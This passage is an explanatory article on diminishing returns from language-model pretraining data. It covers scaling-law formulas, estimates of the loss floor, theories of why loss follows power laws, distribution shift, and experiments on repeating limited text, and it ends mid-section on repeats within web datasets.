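# Diminishing returns from pretraining data, and the limits that distribution shift sets on pretrained models

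## Pretraining, learning curves and distribution shift

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a large language model. Engineers gather a very large body of text from web pages, books, news and computer code, and adjust a neural network until it predicts that text well. Later stages train the same network for particular uses. More pretraining text usually makes a better model, but each addition usually helps less than the one before, so developers eventually have to decide whether another trillion words are worth adding. A separate difficulty is that people use these models on problems that differ from the training text, and collecting more text may not reduce that difference.

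### Predicting text and scoring the prediction

At each step, the network receives some text and produces a ranked list of possible next tokens, each with a probability (Wolfram, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, 2023). A token is usually a word or part of one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained on a collection of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

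English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and, by Wolfram's count, 60 trillion possible triples. All the text ever written is far too little to get reliable probabilities for these by counting, so the network has to estimate probabilities for sequences that never occur in its training text. It does so with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

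Take the sentence "The tea was cold." and suppose that a model gave these (invented) probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | tea | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The tea | was | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The tea was | cold | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The tea was cold | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. The average of the four penalties, 2.88, is the model's loss on this sentence, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, the size that Kaplan and colleagues used, would have a penalty of 10.8 on each token. Even a drop of 0.1 in the average loss means that the model gives the right token about 10 per cent more probability, averaged geometrically.

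A network could score well on its training text by memorising it, so researchers measure the loss on held-out text, which they exclude from training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this.

### The learning curve and its formula

A learning curve plots error or loss on new cases against the amount of training data. In the formal definition that Viering and Loog (2021) give in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, each point is an expected value, the average result of training separately on many training sets of the same size. They use "training curve" for the progress of a single run. Many researchers use one name for both, and the confusion has had consequences, discussed below. Not all learning curves fall steadily. Viering and Loog collect cases in which more data made the learner worse, and conclude that no one shape fits every curve.

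For language models the standard description is a formula, or scaling law, from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which researchers find by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

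E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose writers followed "The tea was" with "hot" half the time and "cold" the other half. The best possible forecast would give each word a probability of 0.5 and have a loss of 0.69 whichever word came next, and more training data would not improve it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that, for text in general, successful training eliminates the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and the remaining loss is the text's entropy rate, or average unpredictability per token.

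The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. Even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate the true probabilities. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, since the network has taken a finite number of training steps on a finite sample. Both terms are power laws. Multiplying D by ten divides the last term by the same number however large D already is, so each further reduction of the same absolute size needs more text than the one before.

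E cannot be measured directly. In the 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a text, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that language models now train on essentially the same task. But a model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy, so E has to be estimated by fitting the curve, and the estimates differ. Hoffmann and colleagues got 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got 1.82.

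In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained models on successively doubled portions of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found power laws in all four, mostly with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, and better architectures lowered the curves without making them steeper. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended the finding to model size and computing power. They recommended using a tenfold larger computing budget to make the model 5.5 times larger and add only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the confusion mentioned above. Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate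 schedule for all its runs, but the loss halfway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end there. To test their own advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens to each parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often exceed it on purpose because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes with the budget because the estimates of α and β are nearly equal. *Skaling* (2026) offers a rival formula with mostly lower prediction errors.

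### Why a curve looks flat

Whether a learning curve looks flat depends a good deal on the paper it is drawn on. Imagine a model large enough for its size not to matter, a floor of 1.70, and a data term that halves with every tenfold increase in tokens, which corresponds to a β of about 0.3:

| Training tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.700 | 1.000 |
| 10 billion | 2.200 | 0.500 |
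| 100 billion | 1.950 | 0.250 |
| 1 trillion | 1.825 | 0.125 |
| 10 trillion | 1.763 | 0.063 |

On linear axes, the first four rows fall in the leftmost tenth of the plot. The loss falls by only 0.06 across the rest, so the curve seems to drop steeply and then flatten. If we subtract the floor from the loss and use logarithmic scales on both axes, so that equal distances represent equal ratios, the five points lie on a straight line with no sign of levelling off. Viering and Loog recommend logarithmic axes because linear ones can hide small gains that still matter.

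However, the logarithmic plot is straight only if one subtracts the right floor, E. If one subtracts the wrong value or none at all, this plot bends too. The two published estimates of E differ by about 0.12, which equals all the improvement still possible at one trillion tokens in the invented example above.

Saturation is the general name for the flattening of a measured curve, and it has at least four causes that call for different responses.

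The model may be near the loss floor, where more data of the same kind does little to reduce the loss. Hestness and colleagues drew this "irreducible error region" at the end of their sketch of a typical learning curve, after a region of near-guessing on very small datasets and a long power-law region. They had reached it only on toy problems, and *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) likewise placed most large applications of its day in the power-law region. More data could still help on other tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that larger image models kept improving at classifying pictures, after further training for that task, when their original loss had nearly levelled off. That experiment varied model size rather than data, but it shows that the last small part of the loss can hold useful information.

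A learning curve also flattens when the model is too small for its data. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a network with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. In the formula, the term A/N^α does not shrink as D grows, so a small network's curve flattens even though a larger network could still learn more from the same audio.

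The developer may instead have run out of fresh data. The formula assumes that the network trains on each token once, and repeating a page helps less than adding a new one. Different sources rarely run out at the same time. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes through its copy of Wikipedia but only about a fifth of its news articles. Training for longer on a fixed dataset can also make the network worse, because it begins to fit accidents of the sample. Kaplan and colleagues stopped each run on a limited dataset once the held-out loss stopped falling.

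The last cause is the limit on a test's maximum score. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, its score can rise by only one more point, whatever else it learns. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study this condition, called benchmark saturation, in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Loss has no such maximum, which is one reason researchers keep plotting it, although users care more about task performance.

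Poor training settings can produce a curve that looks like any of these. When their larger language models deviated from the power law, Hestness and colleagues found that adjusting the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence of data sufficiency, the point past which more data of the same kind no longer improves performance enough to matter for a stated purpose. The curve alone doesn't show whether an improvement matters, because that depends on the purpose. Lowering loss by 0.06 with nine trillion extra tokens might be worthwhile for one developer but not for another.

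### When use differs from training

Held-out text normally comes from the same distribution as the training text, meaning that each kind of text appears about as often in both. A learning curve on held-out text shows the average loss over that distribution, so it can keep falling while performance on other distributions stays poor.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines distribution shift as any difference between the distributions of the training data and the test data. Its everyday examples include a recommendation system trained on the tastes of American users and then used in another country, and an image recogniser trained on photographs and then given paintings. Cases from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and cases from a different one are called out-of-distribution.

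Some distribution shifts are mild. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages linked from Reddit and tested them on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. The loss on these test sets was higher than on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. This is encouraging, but books and encyclopedia articles are not very different from the pages people link to on Reddit.

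How bad a shift can get depends partly on support, the set of cases that a distribution can produce with non-zero probability. Someone who learns to drive in a town where it rains twice a year and never snows will eventually meet rain if she takes enough lessons, because rain is within the support of her lessons. Snow is outside it, so more lessons in the same town won't help her meet it. A case can be new and still be within the support. Most twenty-word passages that people write today are new, yet the training distribution could easily have produced many of them.

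A model may still cope with a case outside the support of its training distribution. A driver new to snow already knows what the steering wheel does, and some of that knowledge carries over. Yu and colleagues state that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution, but most practical cases are less extreme.

The problem is harder to define for open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the possible situations in advance because they depend on later events, other people or the system's own actions. Running a small shop is open-ended, while sorting letters by postcode is not. A supplier may go bankrupt, a customer may ask for something no one has asked for before, and a price cut on Monday may change who comes in on Tuesday. Because the shopkeeper's own decisions help determine which situations come next, no fixed collection of past cases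 is sure to match them.

"More data" can mean several things. More lessons in the same town give the driver more samples from the same distribution, so D rises in the formula and the constants stay the same. A winter course in the mountains broadens the distribution to include snow. D rises again, but the constants may change, because E is the entropy of a particular mixture of text and a new mixture has its own. Some regularities do survive such a change. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance between model size and data on web text as on computer code. The driver can also keep learning after she passes her test, from the roads she actually takes, including those she reaches by a wrong turn. A pretrained model with fixed parameters cannot learn this way, because text in a prompt can change its answer but leaves the parameters the same.

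Evidence about one of these ways of adding experience does not necessarily apply to another. We also need to distinguish when more data of the same kind stops being worth adding from what the model still hasn't learned at that point.

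## Theory of learning curves: why each further token teaches less

### The return on the next trillion tokens

When a developer adds fresh text and keeps the model the same size, only one part of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula changes, the data term B/D^β. Its derivative gives the marginal return to data, which is the drop in loss per additional token:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial D} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{1+\beta}}$$

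The return per token falls much faster than the data term itself because its exponent is 1 + β rather than β. With the published β of 0.28, ten times as much data roughly halves the data term but divides the return on one more token by 19.

Hoffmann and colleagues published a B of 410.7. In their refit, Besiroglu and colleagues got a B of 2,085 and a β of 0.366. The table gives the data term under both sets of constants, and how much a further trillion tokens of new text would lower the loss.

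| Training tokens | Data term (published) | Drop from next trillion (published) | Data term (refit) | Drop from next trillion (refit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.085 | 0.019 |
| 10 trillion | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.037 | 0.0013 |
| 100 trillion | 0.05 | 0.00014 | 0.016 | 0.00006 |

Every row is an extrapolation, because the original runs used between 5 and 500 billion tokens. Within that range, the two sets of constants nearly agree. For a model so large that its size no longer matters, the published constants give a loss of 2.03 at 100 billion tokens, and the other set gives 2.01. At 100 trillion tokens, the losses are 1.74 and 1.83. The published constants predict more improvement from further data mainly because their loss floor is lower.

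Besiroglu and colleagues trace the disagreement to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team rounded β from 0.2849, the value in the comments of their source file, to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also stopped before it found the best constants, because they averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The refit is probably the better guide. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published constants imply about 70. But the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered are accurate only to about 0.01, and the standard error on their B is 1,293.

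Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, find that the formula often fits worse than separate curves for each model size, and they see no strong theoretical basis for it. So the table is useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

### Rare cases

Why should the loss follow a power law at all? One family of explanations starts from the fact that a few things in text are common and most are rare. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, works with about the simplest learner possible. It memorises every case it meets, together with the right answer, and fails on every case it has not met. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the chance that the next case is new:

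$$\mathbb{E}_n = \sum_i \theta_i\,(1-\theta_i)^n$$

Here θ_i is the probability that the next example is case i, and (1 − θ_i)^n is the probability that case i never came up in the previous n examples.

Suppose a trainee at a help desk studies recordings of past calls and learns to handle every kind of fault she hears. There are infinitely many kinds, and the kth most common has a probability proportional to 1/k². The most common kind makes up 61 per cent of calls, the second 15 per cent and the tenth 0.6 per cent. She soon hears all the common kinds, and the extremely rare ones hardly ever come up, so after n calls, most of the new faults she encounters are of kinds with a probability of roughly 1/n. If we replace the sum over kinds with an integral, the chance that the next fault is new to her is about 0.69/√n.

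| Calls studied | Kinds of fault heard | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 138 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,380 | 0.07% |

With a hundred times as many recordings, the chance that the next call reports a new fault falls only tenfold. Every call comes from the same list of faults with the same probabilities, so new faults keep appearing even without distribution shift.

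The number of different words in a text also grows more slowly than the text's length, a regularity that linguists call Heaps' law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) deduces the scaling law from word frequencies by way of vocabulary growth, and states the assumption needed at each step.

More generally, if the kth case has probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a), the error in Hutter's model falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). In the help desk example, a = 1, so the error falls as n^(−1/2). Word frequencies in ordinary text are roughly proportional to 1/k, so a is close to zero and the curve is much flatter. If a = 0.1, a hundredfold increase in examples removes only about a third of the error.

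If a model has a fixed number of quantities to estimate, its error usually falls with an exponent of 1/2 or 1, depending on how the error is measured. Researchers had measured exponents below 1/2. Hutter therefore wants an endless list, because he conjectures that the data have unbounded complexity and that no finite model can capture everything in them.

Hutter calls his learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, and doesn't know whether the relation between the two exponents holds outside this model. Most obviously, the learner never generalises, whereas a good language model can complete "2534 + 7261 =" without having seen that sum.

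### Rare skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a long tail of skills rather than cases. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate facts and abilities, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, the network learns the most useful quanta first, and how often each one is needed follows a power law.

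Suppose the kth quantum is useful on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and that a network needs the same fixed number of relevant examples to learn any quantum. Then D examples are enough to learn a number of quanta proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). If each missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss whenever it is needed, the total loss from missing quanta is proportional to the number learned, raised to the power −a. Combining these results gives a learning curve in which this loss is proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)), which has Hutter's exponent again. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same reasoning for repeated text, since a second pass over a corpus contains no rare skill that the first pass lacked.

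Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that the mechanism can work. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to determine whether a particular three out of 100 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. As the training set grew, the network went from failure to success rather suddenly on each subtask, learning the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell along a smooth power law.

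Real language models fit the hypothesis less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a family of openly available models, on about 10 million individual tokens. On a few tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta at once. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Some later work supports their view. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues that measuring a language model's loss separately on groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that the average hides.

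The quantization model also predicts how the scaling exponents are related, but this prediction matches the measurements less well. If α is the exponent for model size, the exponent for data, β, should be α/(1+α). Hoffmann's published α of 0.34 gives a β of 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. But those published values come from a fit that stopped too early. The refit gives a predicted β of 0.26 and a measured β of 0.37 (standard error 0.02).

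*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that one step in the model's reasoning, that learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency, holds only for the simplest training algorithm. Its alternative "domino" model has equal exponents for model size and training steps. If each training step uses new data, this is closer to the refit's 0.35 and 0.37, but the paper does not claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

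Another objection is that some skills depend on others. One cannot learn long division before subtraction, however often long division comes up. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quantization hypothesis usually treats skills as independent and leaves the dependencies between them largely unexplored. If prerequisites matter, extra text about a rare skill may do little until the model has learned the skills it depends on, and frequency alone will not predict the order in which the model learns them.

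### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offer a different explanation that doesn't require a list of separate skills. They start from the data's dimension, which is the number of independent ways the data can vary that matter for the task. Photographs of one face that differ only in how far the head turns and tilts have two dimensions, even if each picture has a million pixels.

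One theory treats a network as dividing the space its data occupy into small regions and fitting a simple function in each. In d dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions, and so 2^d times as many parameters. If the network fits a straight-line function in each region, its error falls with the square of the width. The excess loss, whether measured as squared error or as cross-entropy above its floor, falls with the fourth power. It is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. Halving the excess loss takes twice as many parameters in four dimensions and about a thousand times as many in 40.

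Sharma and Kaplan derived this for model size, assuming plentiful data, but the geometry suggests a similar problem for data. In d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring training examples also takes 2^d times as many examples, so when d is large, a new case stays fairly far from every training example.

In their main test, Sharma and Kaplan had networks imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled, and the exponents were very close to 4/d. The match was weaker for language, where the known exponent for GPT-type models implied about 53 dimensions but they measured at least 90 inside the networks. Their theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent when the data has some simple structure, but a bound that far off doesn't predict much.

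The geometric and long-tail explanations may both be right, under different conditions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both from one model, in which the structure of the data determines which explanation applies. In that model, a network learns its quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than one by one as Michaud and colleagues assumed.

### Predicting the exponent from text

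Until recently nobody could calculate a language model's data exponent from the text itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* attempts this by working out how much of the preceding text a model can use for prediction. The word "not" forty tokens ago may affect the next token, but the correlation is weak, and in a small sample it can't be distinguished from noise.

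With D training tokens, the noise in measured correlations between tokens shrinks as D^(−1/2). If correlations fade with distance n as n^(−c), the longest distance at which they are usable grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls with the length n of usable context as n^(−g), the loss above its floor falls as D^(−g/(2c)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models, g was 0.325 and c was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. The measured learning curves were consistent with both exponents. This agreement is attractive because the theory had no constant left to adjust, although measuring g required trained networks. The figures imply that doubling the context a model can use takes about 3.4 times as much text for TinyStories and 3.7 times as much for Wikipedia. But the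 usable contexts in these experiments were only a few tens of tokens long. Nobody has yet checked whether the same limit applies to models that train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at a time.

Barkeshli and colleagues raise a problem for all explanations that attribute the power law to the data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next step of a random walk among about 8,000 points with 50,000 random links. Neither the links nor the walks had any power-law structure. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average data exponent of 0.75.

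A smooth power law is therefore not enough to establish a long tail. But the power law is less surprising here than it sounds. Barkeshli and colleagues show that counting the steps in a finite table of this sort would give an exponent of 1. Language models need an explanation mainly because their exponents are much lower.

For language, they trained two-layer transformers on real text and on simplified versions, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout, but removing distant correlations should have changed it if they set the exponent. Their figure for real text is also about three times the values for TinyStories and Wikipedia, but the two teams used different texts, models and fitting methods, so it is hard to say which is right. Both agree that each token adds less than the one before, but the rate is still uncertain.

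### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have badly misread the scaling laws. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and asks how much of each resource a given accuracy requires. Using the 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues, he calculates that the required computing grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Doubling accuracy through data alone would therefore take about 2,000 times as much text. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much computing, and he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that each further halving would take another factor of a million. He accepts that the laws are impressively smooth and long-lasting, but considers them evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

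The exact powers are questionable because they leave out the loss floor. Barkeshli and colleagues find that this omission can make exponents look less than half as large as they are. Halving the part of the loss that data can remove takes about 12 times the data with Hoffmann's published constants and 7 times with the refit. A power law with a floor bends on logarithmic axes just as the Chinchilla curve does, so the bend does not establish Ord's conclusion that returns are even worse than a power law. These corrections don't improve the outlook for total loss, because on text with a floor of about 1.7, no amount of computing will bring it from 3 down to 1.5.

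Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, accepts that returns diminish. In a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), he replies that researchers knew this, had measured it, and used the power laws to design their models. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* he proposes reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known laws predict. This convention would be useful because scaling further can be a bad investment even when the results follow the scaling law exactly.

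Whether training on more tokens is a bad investment depends on what the drop in loss is worth, and equal drops can differ in value. Suppose a model learns the notation of a small branch of chemistry, which matters for one token in a million, and its loss on those tokens falls by 5. The average loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to see on a plot, but a chemist in that field may now have a reason to use the model. Small gains in reliability per step can also let a model finish longer tasks.

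Ord grants that real-world effects may scale much better than the loss. He notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it, and that each was a perceptible leap. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes a related point about compute spent answering questions, arguing that a single $100,000 query might be worth the price if it solved an open research problem.

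Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, gives a mathematical example of a gain that the loss does not directly measure. In his model, some problems are inherently less predictable than others. The system can try each problem several times, and a perfect checker recognises any success. More training data lowers the loss at the usual rate, but it also makes the failure rate fall faster with each further attempt, up to a limit set by the hardest problems. Because the model is linear and perfect checkers are rare, the example illustrates a possibility without measuring how much real systems gain.

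Ord is right that a given improvement in loss comes to require enormous resources. The reply shows only that the value of that improvement is a separate question. The improvement may be valuable, but the last trillion training tokens might also teach a model things that nobody needs.

### The assumption behind the curves

These theories all measure the loss on new cases from the training distribution. In Hutter's formula the same θ_i appears twice, once for how often a case comes up in training and once for how often it comes up afterwards. If its probability in use is some other number, q_i, the expected error becomes:

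$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-\theta_i)^n$$

Suppose the help desk's company starts selling in a country with a different electricity supply, and 5 per cent of calls now concern a fault that never occurs in the old recordings. For that fault θ_i is zero, so (1 − θ_i)^n equals 1 for every n, and the trainee will fail on those calls however many old recordings she studies.

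## Training experiments with a limited stock of text

Developers of language models can train on the same text more than once, but a repeat pass takes as much computing as the first and usually teaches the model less. They face this choice because their computing power grows much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing used for pretraining quadruples every year while the text on the web grows by 3 per cent. If both rates held for five years, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computing and 16 per cent more text.

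### The stock of public text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for low-quality pages and for repeated training on the better ones. They expected developers to be training on datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032. The date depends heavily on the assumptions. The same group had earlier predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, a forecast that Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues cite in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023).

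More recent papers describe the supply of text differently but don't offer a new count. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, write that developers have already exhausted the high-quality public text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write that raw text is abundant but text that passes strict filters is scarce. Both can be right, since a strict enough filter makes any stock small. Many languages have long been short of text, and one web collection holds only roughly 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian after filtering.

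### The value of another pass

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to find out what repeated text is worth. A complete pass through a dataset is called an epoch. They replace the number of training tokens in the loss formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first, so four passes mean R = 3. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss in a single pass. The first U on the right is the first pass, counted in full, and the rest is the combined value of the repeats.

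The exponential comes from assuming that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which the exponential approximates. R* sets how slowly the value fades, and its fitted value of 15.4 makes each pass worth about 94 per cent of the previous one. As R grows, the exponential shrinks to zero and D′ approaches (1 + R*) times U, so the text is never worth more than 16.4 times its own length.

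Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens. On the web text that Muennighoff and colleagues used, the data term of the loss is 1,488/D′^0.353.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Data term | Data term if all the text were fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.085 | 0.073 |
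| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Three extra passes over the same text lower the loss by 0.073, almost as much as 300 billion tokens of new text would. Going from 40 passes to 100 takes two and a half times as much computing and lowers the loss by 0.002.

Measurements as well as the formula support the advice not to worry about the first four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens. On 19 language tasks, the researchers found no significant difference up to about four passes. They saw worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same work as finding that the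 gains end at 40.

Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced part of the English text with code. Models trained on half English and half Python did no worse on the language tasks, so a developer could double the data by adding code and then repeat the mixture four times.

The formula's inventors acknowledge a serious limitation. D′ can only rise or level off, so the predicted loss never gets worse with another pass. In the experiments, however, loss began to worsen partway through some runs with 44 passes, and the team excluded from the fit runs in which repetition clearly did harm.

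### When another pass does harm

Lovelace and colleagues treat the harm as a separate cost. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their law, repeated tokens count in full in the data term, and a penalty is added for overfitting:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

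The penalty grows with every repeat, and it grows faster when the model is large relative to its data. With ordinary training settings, P is 0.023, so each repeat adds 0.023 nats to the penalty for a model with as many parameters as fresh tokens. Each further repeat helps less but adds the same penalty, so the loss must eventually rise. For 200 million tokens, the fitted constants imply that the loss is lowest after about ten passes for a model with 200 million parameters and after about three for a model with a billion.

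This one-constant penalty explains 95 per cent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-data formula. A version with four constants fits even better, and each repeat in that version adds a larger penalty than the one before.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimated the value of repeated text without relying on a fitted law. For each model size, they measured the loss after training on different amounts of fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each run on repeated text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that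 they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than that single pass, a result the effective-data formula cannot represent.

These results also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. If every model gets the same billion tokens, the best number of passes falls from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. But if the text grows in proportion to the model, the best number on general web text stays near four. Someone who moves to a larger model but keeps the old dataset should therefore make fewer passes.

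The table compares how many passes over the text gave the lowest loss in several experiments. Weight decay, discussed below, limits overfitting by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step.

| Experiment | Parameters | Different tokens | Weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | about 140–420 million | 100 million | 0.1 | 20–60 |
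| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| Chai and Xiong | 127 million | 1 billion | none | 15 |
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | 1 billion | none | 4 |

Kim's largest model had seven parameters for every token, compared with Chai and Xiong's two, and still benefited from twice as many passes. Stronger weight decay is the likely reason. The first row is harder to explain, because those models were also large for their data but had only ordinary weight decay. The teams used different network designs, training programs and text, and nobody has repeated the experiments without these differences. For a model with about 20 training tokens per parameter, it is fairly safe to assume that four passes do almost no harm. Beyond that, the safe number depends on the training settings.

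The teams also disagree about how to use extra computing once the text has run out. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting more of it into additional passes than into a larger model, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend the reverse above a certain computing budget. To test their advice, Lovelace and colleagues used 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 arithmetic operations to train a model with 950 million parameters for seven passes, following the effective-data formula, and the same resources to train one with 2.2 billion parameters for three passes, following their own law. The larger model's loss was 0.09 lower.

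They trace the disagreement to the data behind the older formula. Muennighoff's team took the formula's constants for fresh text from Hoffmann's experiments, and those constants fit the team's own single-pass runs poorly. When the constants are fitted to those runs instead, the older formula also favours larger models. This criticism of the formula is convincing, but the new constants do not explain the result of an actual run that Muennighoff's team used to test its advice. In that test, with 25 billion tokens and over 400 times as much computing, a model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula recommends reached a lower loss. Chai and Xiong take a position in between and would increase the model's size and the number of passes at about the same rate until the loss stops falling. In their fits the choice matters little near the optimum, which may be why the dispute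 has lasted.

The order of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong trained some models on each portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next. These models ended with losses up to 0.46 bits per byte (more than one nat per token) higher than models that went through the whole dataset each time. Repetition also worked less well for computer code than for books.

### Repeats inside a larger dataset

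In the experiments described so far, every page appeared equally often in the training data. In a real web collection, most pages appear once and a few, such as licence agreements and copied news stories, appear many times. Chudnovsky and colleagues imitated this by drawing 90 per cent of the training tokens from fresh documents and 10 per cent from a small pool that they repeated. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so they repeated smaller pools more times.

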